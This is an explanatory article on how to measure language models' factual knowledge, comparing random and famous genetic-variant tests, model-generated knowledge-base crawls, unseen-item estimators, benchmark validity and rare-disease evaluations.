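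| Test | Accuracy if it guesses | Accuracy if it declines | Net score if it guesses | Net score if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous variants | 90.8 | 90.0 | 81.6 | 90.0 |
| Random variants | 8.1 | 0.1 | −83.8 | 0.1 |

Guessing changes the accuracy by less than one point on famous variants but makes it about 80 times as high on random ones, although the model knows the same facts whether or not it guesses. It also changes the net score about ten times as much on random variants as on famous ones. Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT on obscure films is probably a milder case of the same problem, since the lead came largely with more frequent attempts.

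A right answer is also much weaker evidence of knowledge on the random variants than on the famous ones. If the model guesses when it doesn't know, about 99% of its right answers on the famous variants come from knowledge, but only about 1% of those on the random variants do. A question that is harder to guess raises the share for random variants. If the test asks for the gene and the model guesses evenly among 20,000 genes, that share would be about 95%.

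Even that figure depends on how the model guesses, because long genes contain more variants. CNTNAP2, one of the longest human genes, covers about 2.3 million of the genome's 3.1 billion letters. If the model named CNTNAP2 whenever it lacked the fact, it would guess right on roughly one in a thousand random variants, about as often as it has the fact. Only about half of its right answers would then come from knowledge. A near-zero score on random variants should therefore be checked for lucky guesses, just as a high score should.

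A wrong answer on a random rsID probably means that the model lacks the fact, since most variants in dbSNP appear in no paper. For a famous variant, the model more likely has the fact but failed to recall it. Leading models had stored nearly all the random Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so a wrong answer there is weaker evidence of missing knowledge. Whether failures in a random sample point to missing knowledge therefore depends on how well the training text covered the pool.

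A test maker can check whether the model has a fact it failed to give by asking the question again as multiple choice. For an rsID, the options could be the right gene and three others drawn at random from the same chromosome. If the model picks the right gene about a quarter of the time, it is doing no better than chance, and there is no sign that it has the missing facts. If it does clearly better over several hundred variants, it had some of the facts but failed to recall them.

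## Can a model's knowledge be measured without choosing the questions first?

Most of the tests described so far start with questions that someone chose, by hand or through a template. The alternative is to have the model generate factual statements and then check them. This avoids availability bias in the choice of facts, but the output may omit things the model knows, and many of the statements are hard to check.

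### How GPTKB grows from one entity

The GPTKB collections come from crawls, which start with Vannevar Bush and turn each new name in an answer into the subject of another request. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first crawl, which used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model gave its facts as three-part statements, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". It then sorted the last parts of these statements into names, such as MIT, and other values, such as dates, and the researchers asked about the names next. They stopped after ten rounds, and a program merged relations and categories with the same meaning, such as "isA" and "instanceOf".

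In total, they asked about 5.8 million names and received statements about 2.9 million. The same team has since crawled two larger models. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the latest version. The last two columns of the table show the results of automatically checking 1,000 random statements against web pages.

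| Version | Model | Statements | Entities | Cost | Time | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 27 hours | 31% | 7% |
| 1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 18 days | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 70 days | 92.8% | 0.5% |

The original crawl has the fewest true statements, but it also has fewer false ones than version 1.5, because the first check rated 61% of statements as merely plausible, meaning that the search results fitted them but did not confirm them. In version 1.5, only 5% were rated plausible. Such a large drop probably reflects changes in the checking as well as in the models. The 2024 study also compared three models under the same check, on about 20,000 entities each. Web pages confirmed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's statements, 69% of Llama 3.1 70B's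 and 78% of GPT-4o's.

People also checked small samples of the later versions. Hu and colleagues report that people rated 75% of 100 statements from version 1.5 true and 14% false. For version 2.0, people rated 94.5% of 200 statements true and 2% false.

### Why the number of statements is a poor measure

The total number of statements depends on when the researchers stop and how they count entities, so the much smaller total in version 2.0 than in version 1.5 does not show that GPT-5.1 knows less than GPT-4.1. In version 2.0, every entity has a short description as well as a name, and a model compares each new name with the closest existing entries before adding it. If the researchers had identified entities by name alone, they would have counted 2.3 million entities in the same crawl instead of 1.6 million. They would also have confused about 132,000 entities with others of the same name,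 such as the city of Munich and the film *Munich*.

The wording of the request also affects how many facts a model lists. Hu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that it might list 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects, but only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. About 860,000 entities, or 30% of the total, had 10 statements each. In many of these cases, the model was probably following the suggested number rather than running out of facts.

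A single request also produces only some of what a model can state. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 of the answers had about 21 statements each and together contained 79 different statements, though some were paraphrases. In the full crawl, the researchers asked about each name only once.

The number of statements that prove correct is a lower limit on how much the model knows. A crawl also has no sampling frame, so nobody can use the number of genetic variants it finds to calculate the model's accuracy across all variants.

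### Statements that nobody can confirm or refute

*LLMpedia* uses the same kind of crawl to produce encyclopedia articles. The model writes an article about a subject, and the links in the article become the next subjects. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles this way, and the open models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 120,000 each.

To check an article, another model extracts up to ten claims and compares them with Wikipedia or with pages from 133 selected websites. The search for evidence uses only the subject's name, so the article's claims cannot influence which pages it finds. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims about subjects it covered, contradicted 1.2%, and left 30.5% unsettled.

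The unsettled share grew with distance from the starting point. For subjects one link away from Vannevar Bush, Wikipedia supported 94% of claims and left 4% unsettled. For subjects six links away, it supported 56% and left 43% unsettled. It contradicted no more than 2% at any distance.

*LLMpedia* interprets the unsettled claims as knowledge that the available evidence cannot confirm. Some of these claims are surely true. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, for example, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims, and the other websites supported five of the remaining six. But a false claim about an obscure subject is also hard to contradict, because few pages discuss the subject. If a model invents a birthplace for a little-known engineer, the check will usually neither support nor contradict it. The low rate of contradiction is therefore weak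 evidence that the unsettled claims are true. A careful estimate of the share of true claims would be a range from 68.4% to 98.9%.

### Does the starting point matter?

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, restricted crawls to narrow topics so that they could finish. They crawled GPT-4.1-mini on three topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the companies in Germany's DAX 40 share index. All 30 crawls finished. The Babylon crawls took about three hours and found about 1,670 entities on average.

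Any two Babylon crawls shared about a third of their combined entities, so roughly half of the entities in one also appeared in the other. Ten crawls from different starting points, including King Hammurabi and the Akkadian language, overlapped just as much as ten from the same starting point. The starting point therefore seems to matter little if the crawl can finish.

The overlap was greater for popular entities. It was 51% for the most popular quarter of those in Wikidata, but only 22% for entities not in Wikidata. Some of the mismatches were only differences in spelling. Still, the results of a single crawl are fairly stable for popular entities and much less so for obscure ones.

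The language and the model affected the results more than the starting point did. A crawl in Turkish found 412 entities, while one in Italian had reached 11,759 when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours. The Italian crawl kept producing variants of the same thing, such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 4 Scout had listed about 440,000 entities when its crawls were cut off, and most of its statements were made up. In such cases, a larger total indicates a failed crawl, not greater knowledge.

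Crawls of general knowledge have not finished, so their results also depend on which subjects come up first. When *LLMpedia* compared the first 120,000 articles from each of its three models, only 20,417 subjects appeared in all three sets, or 17% of each set. *LLMpedia* attributes this to real differences in knowledge, partly because the starting point had little effect on the Babylon crawls. But those crawls had finished, whereas a subject missing from one of these sets might have come up later. Even three Babylon crawls of the same model had only 564 to 689 entities in common, or 34–41% of an average crawl. The three models probably do know different things, but the low overlap exaggerates how different they are. *LLMpedia* acknowledges that omitting a fact is not evidence that the model lacks it.

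### BeQu: open prompts about a fixed list of entities

BeQu, short for "Beyond Questions", combines an open prompt with a fixed list of entities. Giordano and Razniewski drew 10,000 Wikipedia titles for the list. For each one, they use the GPTKB request, which doesn't specify which facts the model should give.

For each entity, a model extracted about 110 reference statements from the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the tested model's statements that these texts support, and recall is the share of the reference statements that the tested model's answer covers. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low.

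In September and October 2026, they tested 20 models on 500 of the entities, with five runs per model. Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, judged 1,000 statements for each score in each run. In a sample of 200, 80% of its verdicts matched human ones. The table shows the scores of seven of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 34.9 | 45.2 |
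| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 26.4 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 25.0 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1 | 24.6 | 34.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.4 | 12.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

The top three were commercial models. The open model Kimi K2.5 came fourth and Claude Opus 4.6 fifth, but from second to fifth place, the differences between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish them. Among the ten open models, larger ones generally scored higher.

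No model had a recall above 35%, but this doesn't mean the models lack the remaining facts. An answer with 20 statements can hardly cover 110 reference statements, even if some of those overlap. When the researchers raised the suggested number of facts in the prompt, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7% to about 27% and then levelled off.

Reasoning effort also changed the results for some models. Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 17.2% at low effort and 30.6% at high effort. At low effort it gave no statements for 90 of the 500 entities, compared with 15 at high effort. Its weights were the same, so much of the difference must come from how readily it stated facts. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed much less.

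A comparison of successive OpenAI models on 200 entities suggests the same. F1 was 16.5% for GPT-5, 41.7% for GPT-5.1, 23.4% for GPT-5.2 and 44.3% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 probably scored lower than GPT-5.1 because it gave fewer facts, and is unlikely to have lost nearly half of what GPT-5.1 knew. Its recall was only 13.5%, but its precision, at 87.7%, was the highest of the nine models compared.

Models may also withhold facts about particular subjects. In a separate set with 100 entities from each of ten fields, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, but for no more than 16 entities in any other field. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training is the cause. If so, low recall for people would partly reflect a privacy rule rather than missing facts.

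The researchers also asked three models about 100 things that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 produced statements about 22 of them, compared with 43 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 91 for Llama 4 Scout. This is another reason not to count unsettled statements about obscure subjects as knowledge.

### The sampling problem returns

Researchers who use an open prompt don't have to choose which facts to ask about, but they still have to choose the entities. BeQu's main list is a filtered random sample of Wikipedia, so its scores are averages over reasonably well-documented articles. About 62% of the entities have fewer than 20 statements in Wikidata and only 5% have 50 or more, so the score depends mostly on the less popular ones.

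The filter may also favour entities that language models know. Llama 4 Scout rated how informative each candidate was, and its ratings were almost a point higher than human ones on a five-point scale. Giordano and Razniewski suggest this is because the model knows something about more of the entities than a person does. If so, entities it had never encountered were less likely to enter the test.

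The same prompt would not improve the results of a random test of genetic variants. If a model has stored nothing about a random rsID, asking for everything it knows will elicit no more than asking for the gene. An open prompt helps most when the model knows something about an entity but not the particular fact that a template tests.

### Estimating what a model has not yet named

Another approach is to ask a model for examples repeatedly, then estimate how many it would name if the questioning continued. More than half of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 came up only once, which suggests that many others nearly appeared.

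Statisticians have long used this idea. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Fisher, Corbet and Williams applied it to animal species, and how Efron and Thisted later treated Shakespeare's works as a sample of his vocabulary. They concluded that he knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in those works. *More for less* (2019) describes a related formula that geneticists use to predict how many new variants will turn up in additional samples.

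Suppose a model names one theorem at a time, 100 times, with these results:

| Times named | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of theorems | 20 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It has named 36 different theorems. Let f₁ be the number named once, f₂ the number named twice, and so on. The expected number of new theorems in the next 100 answers is

f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ + … = 20 − 8 + 4 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 16

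The alternating signs come from a series expansion. Suppose a theorem appears at random, on average λ times per 100 answers. The chance that it is missing from the first 100 answers but appears in the next 100 is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λ)). Expanding the second factor as a series gives the chance that the theorem appears exactly once, minus the chance that it appears exactly twice, plus the chance that it appears exactly three times, and so on. Summing over all theorems gives the formula.

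When the further sample is t times as large as the first, the terms become tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − … For another 300 answers, t is 3, and the one theorem named 17 times contributes 3¹⁷, or about 129 million. The formula then predicts about 130 million new theorems from 300 answers, which is absurd.

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) deals with this by smoothing, which gives later terms much less weight. The version used for language models multiplies the term for items seen s times by the probability of at least s successes in k trials, each with success probability 1/(t + 1). With k = 6, the predicted number of new theorems in the next 300 answers is 49.3 − 33.6 + 18.3, or about 34.

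### How many theorems do models know?

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied this smoothed Good–Turing estimator to nine models. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. A theorem counted only if it had a page on Wikipedia or one of two mathematical sites, and a disease only if it was in a standard vocabulary. The table gives the results for six of the models.

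| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Diseases named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues consider the ranking by estimated total more plausible because GPT-4o had more training text. Other estimates are much harder to believe. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters has a higher estimated total than GPT-4o on both subjects, and the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is only 201 theorems.

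This is probably because some models repeat the same famous examples far more than others do. The method estimates what a model would eventually list in response to a particular prompt, so it leaves out theorems that the model could explain if asked but would almost never list. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling all raised the estimates.

The estimates also extend far beyond the data. To test the method, the researchers hid part of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible one. The published totals use t = 100, which means predicting from 600,000 answers what another 60 million would contain. According to *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021), no method can be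 reliable in general beyond a multiple of the sample size on the order of its logarithm, which is about 13 for 600,000 answers.

Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because the estimates levelled off around t = 80. But the smoothed formula always levels off when k is fixed, however many theorems remain. In the small example above, the estimated number of new theorems can never exceed 80 if k is 6, but it approaches 319 if k is 10. Li and colleagues had far more data and found that the choice of k made relatively little difference, but the levelling off is still not evidence that a model has run out of theorems.

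The calculation also treats the answers as independent, but a model that lists 20 theorems at once usually won't repeat one within the list. Li and colleagues also point out that a model can name a theorem without understanding it.

The method would need a stricter check for genetic variants. dbSNP has so many rsIDs that a made-up number may well belong to a real variant. The model would have to name the gene for each rsID, and only correct pairs should count.

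## When is a random sample of the whole pool the right test?

A random sample from a very large pool is the best test for some purposes, such as judging whether a model could replace a database, although it provides little information about famous entries.

### The case for random sampling

A random sample of the whole pool is the right test of whether a model can replace a database. People seldom need a database for its famous entries. A geneticist can read about the sickle-cell variant (rs334) in a textbook, but a database record may be the only source on a variant that one laboratory reported once. Nobody can predict which obscure record someone will need next, so the model must be right about ordinary records, and a random sample measures this directly. A model that scores below 2% on random ClinVar variants cannot replace ClinVar, even if it describes rs334 well.

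Random selection also prevents test makers from choosing items that suit a particular model, deliberately or not. If they publish the database release, the filters and the seed (the number that starts a random-number generator), anyone can redraw the sample and check that nobody swapped items. But test makers still choose the pool and the template, and those choices can matter more than the draw, as Lu and Cosgun's test of ten famous genes shows.

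Random sampling also makes it easy to produce new test items. dbSNP's 1.1 billion rsIDs could supply more than a million tests of 1,000 variants each without repeating one, so memorising the answers to one test would barely help a model on the next. Two random samples from the same frame differ in difficulty only by chance, whereas new questions written by hand may be easier or harder than the old ones.

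Few language-model benchmarks use randomly sampled items. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it for all of them. Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or gave a margin of error when comparing results.

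Convenient data can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, and add that a small, well-designed set can support better conclusions than a large one.

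### A score is valid for a particular use

A written driving test may be a good way to check whether someone knows the road signs but a bad way to check whether they can park, so its validity depends on what we conclude from the scores. Shepard (2016), *Evaluating test validity*, cites professional testing standards that define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. Kane likewise argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that researchers validate interpretations and uses, not the test or its scores.

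Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this idea to machine learning. They divide a broad conclusion into steps and list the conditions that each step needs. Four conclusions that someone might draw from a score below 2% on random ClinVar variants show why this is useful:

- The model would do about as badly on the rest of ClinVar. The random draw supports this directly, provided that the sample is large enough and the model has not trained on the test items in particular.
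- It would do about as badly on other lists. This does not follow, and GPT-4o did much better on the rsIDs that define versions of drug-related genes.
- It knows little about genetics. This is a much broader claim, and a question about one field of a database record cannot support it.
- A product that uses the model should look variants up in a database. This depends on the harm that wrong answers would do and on how well the lookup works.

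A test can also be a better guide to which model is ahead than to how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude this about ImageNet, a test in which models identify what a photograph shows. When researchers collected new photographs by the same procedure, models did about 11–14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Rankings of factual recall may be less stable, since ChatGPT and Llama 2 changed places on films when the weighting changed.

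An advantage of random sampling from a list is that it estimates a clearly defined quantity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a capability such as mathematical reasoning as something that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. The share of ClinVar records that a model gets right is more like height, because someone with enough time could ask the model about every record.

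A benchmark's label may not show what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among tests of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, rankings from tests of different capabilities often agreed as closely as rankings from tests of the same one. This may be partly because some models are better at nearly everything. Whatever the reason, a test's agreement with other "knowledge" tests is weak evidence that it measures knowledge in particular.

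### Asking about every rare disease

A test maker can test every item instead of sampling if the pool is small enough, as Bombieri and colleagues did with the Gene Ontology. *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) tested six models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters) on all 10,892 diseases in Orphanet, a European catalogue of rare diseases. For each disease, the model had to list the main clinical features and the genes that cause it.

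Earlier studies had mostly asked models to diagnose patients. Groza and colleagues did not make this their main test because a limited number of cases is unlikely to represent all rare diseases. For example, the collection of patient records they used later in the study contains 8,174 cases but covers only 516 diseases.

Median recall of genes was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 61% for GPT-4o and 35–50% for the open models. All six models named many genes that the references did not list. These recall scores are far above zero because rare diseases, like the OMIM diseases in GeneTuring, are much better documented than random rsIDs.

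The models did much worse on clinical features. Groza and colleagues measured the overlap between the model's list and the reference list with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If each list has 15 features and they share three, the index is 3/27, or 0.11. The median index was below 0.10 for all six models. A second measure, which gives credit for related features, was about 0.55 out of 1 for the two commercial models and 0.40 for the open ones.

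Testing every disease on the list removes sampling error, but the answer key can still have gaps. Orphanet records clinical features for only 4,281 of the diseases and causal genes for 6,855. The researchers also used annotations from OMIM, but only 6,715 Orphanet diseases have an OMIM counterpart. The scores therefore apply to the better-documented part of the catalogue.

Some answers that counted as wrong were actually right. The researchers reviewed 130 features that the commercial models had given for genetic diseases, all from organ systems that Orphanet did not mention for the disease. They found published evidence for 42%, found another 27% in OMIM, and judged 31% invalid.

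Groza and colleagues found no meaningful link between how common a disease is and how closely a model's list matched Orphanet's. They take this as evidence against the assumption that models merely reflect how often things appear on the web. But rare diseases, like rare variants, can have a large literature, so counting the papers on each disease would better test that assumption.

The study also shows that the same answers can be poor for one use and good for another. The program LIRICAL ranks likely diagnoses by comparing a patient's features with a reference list for each disease. With Claude's lists in place of its usual ones, it did worse than with the OMIM-based annotations but as well as with Orphanet's own. The models did much worse when they diagnosed the same patients directly, and they rarely had the right disease among their first ten suggestions for more than 10% of patients.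 A Jaccard index below 0.10 suggests that Claude's lists would be a poor replacement for Orphanet's, but they might still be useful for a rough ranking of diagnoses.

Few pools of variants are small enough to test in full. dbSNP has about 100,000 times as many entries as Orphanet, so a test of its variants has to use a sample.

### Four uses of a variant test

The right sample depends on who will use the score. The table gives a suitable design for four uses.

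| Use | Pool | Weights | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory interprets patients' rare variants | Variants from recent patients, including new ones | Each occurrence in a patient counts once | The databases that the laboratory uses |
| A member of the public asks about a consumer DNA report | Variants that such reports explain | Number of customers who receive each result | The chatbot's normal settings |
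| A developer decides whether to connect a database | Records that the product should cover | Expected queries, or equal weights if unknown | One test without the database and one with it |
| A researcher estimates what training has stored | The whole database, divided into strata | Every entry counts equally | None |

Laboratories deal mainly with obscure variants. *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance* (Chen, Facio and colleagues, 2023) examined the results of 1.69 million patients at one testing company. About 41% of the patients had at least one variant whose effect on health was uncertain. The 475,284 different uncertain variants occurred 1,368,493 times in total, an average of fewer than three times each. Variants known to cause disease can be just as rare. In *18-Years of single-centre DNA testing in over 7000 index cases*, a study of inherited eye diseases,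 72% of the 2,436 disease-causing variants were each found in only one index case, the first person tested in a family.

A random sample of ClinVar is therefore closer to a laboratory's work than thirty famous variants would be, but it still gives too little weight to variants that recur. In *Molecular findings from 537 individuals with inherited retinal disease*, automatic filters reduced 143,675 variants to 4,542 that specialists had to examine, or about eight per patient. Nearly all were single-letter changes. Only a quarter of the distinct single-letter variants occurred in more than one patient, but they accounted for 61% of the occurrences. Drawing at random from patients' results, rather than from a list of distinct variants, would weight each variant by how often it occurs.

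Patients' results also include variants that no database lists. In *Population-scale genomic medicine with the Hong Kong Genome Project*, 31.1% of the small disease-causing variants in diagnosed patients were new. A model cannot recall these because there is no record of them, and a sample from ClinVar would leave them out. For them, the laboratory needs to test whether the model can combine what is known about the gene, the type of change and the patient's symptoms.

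An overall average may also hide differences between groups of patients. Chen and colleagues found that most other groups had more uncertain variants per gene tested than white Europeans did, yet 58% of the patients were white. A laboratory that serves a different population should sample its own patients or report the groups separately.

Most variants in genetic databases are rare, but a member of the public is likely to come across common ones. In *The average individual genome*, Wright, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) analysed the genomes of about 900,000 people in Britain and the United States. They found that 98.4% of the variants in a typical person's genome are common, meaning that each appears in more than 1% of the copies of that stretch of DNA in the person's ancestry group. *A survey of genome-wide association studies, polygenic scores and UK Biobank* explains that genotyping arrays,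 which many consumer tests use, check only common variants chosen in advance.

Wright and colleagues found the sickle-cell variant in about 8% of copies of the HBB gene among British participants with African ancestry, so roughly 15% of them carry at least one copy. But a random sample of 1,000 dbSNP variants has only about a one-in-a-million chance of including it.

Weighting genetic variants only by how many people carry them would not match what people ask about, because each person has more than four million variants and most have no known effect on health. The test maker should start with the variants that consumer reports explain, then weight each by the number of customers who receive that result. The match would still be approximate, because people ask more questions about alarming results than about reassuring ones.

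The pool changes again if customers receive their whole genome. *Sharing behavior and health care utilization following direct-to-consumer genetic testing* notes that some companies now return raw sequencing data without interpreting it. According to Wright and colleagues, the average genome has one to three rare variants in known disease genes that ClinVar lists as harmful or probably harmful, and about 50 that it lists as uncertain. So someone who asks a chatbot about every rare ClinVar variant in their file will ask mostly about obscure ones.

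For a developer, a small random sample may be enough. Suppose a product must give correct answers for 95% of records. A model that met this standard would get at least 15 of 20 random questions right more than 99.9% of the time. A model with 2% accuracy would probably get none right, so 20 questions would be enough to tell whether the model needs a database.

Checking the finished product takes more work. Lu and Cosgun tested GPT-4o with its index on 100 variants from each of five data sources, and it made no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate for any one source could still be as high as 3%. All the test variants were in the index, so the result does not show how the system handles a variant with no record. A developer should also test variants with no record and questions with misspelt or outdated identifiers.

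A researcher studying what a model stored in training can estimate the model's accuracy over the whole pool with a simple random sample, but a stratified sample also shows which parts of the pool the stored facts are in.

### Do closed-book scores still matter?

There is a good argument that a model's closed-book score no longer matters when the model can query a database. rsIDs are about as arbitrary as telephone numbers, and few people would judge a doctor by how many of those they remember. Stored facts also go out of date. Over the eight years Chen and colleagues studied, the company changed its verdict on 7.3% of the variants it had once called uncertain, and it reclassified 80% of those as harmless or probably harmless. The change to a harmless verdict took two and a half years on average. A model that perfectly recalled older training text would still give patients the old verdict,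 while a database can supply the current one.

A closed-book test can still be useful when a model has search tools, because a lookup can fail or find nothing. Web search barely helped GPT-4o with random variants in GeneTuring. When a search finds nothing useful, the model must decline to answer, guess or rely on what it has stored. A closed-book test that counts refusals separately shows which it tends to do. Background knowledge may also help a model choose the right query or detect a mismatch, such as a record for a kidney gene when the patient has an eye disease. A model would need such knowledge for the new variants in the Hong Kong project even if every database worked perfectly.

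Both arguments are sound, but they concern different kinds of knowledge. A closed-book score on random rsIDs is useful to researchers who study what models retain from training, but hardly matters to a laboratory whose model can query ClinVar. Closed-book knowledge of genes and diseases is more likely to remain useful, because it can help a model interpret a record or decide what to do when there isn't one. The Orphanet study gives some support for this, since Claude's stored knowledge of clinical features was good enough to help rank diagnoses, but it did not test whether a model that knows more also makes better use of a database. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same database and checking whether those with higher closed-book scores on the relevant genes interpret new variants better.
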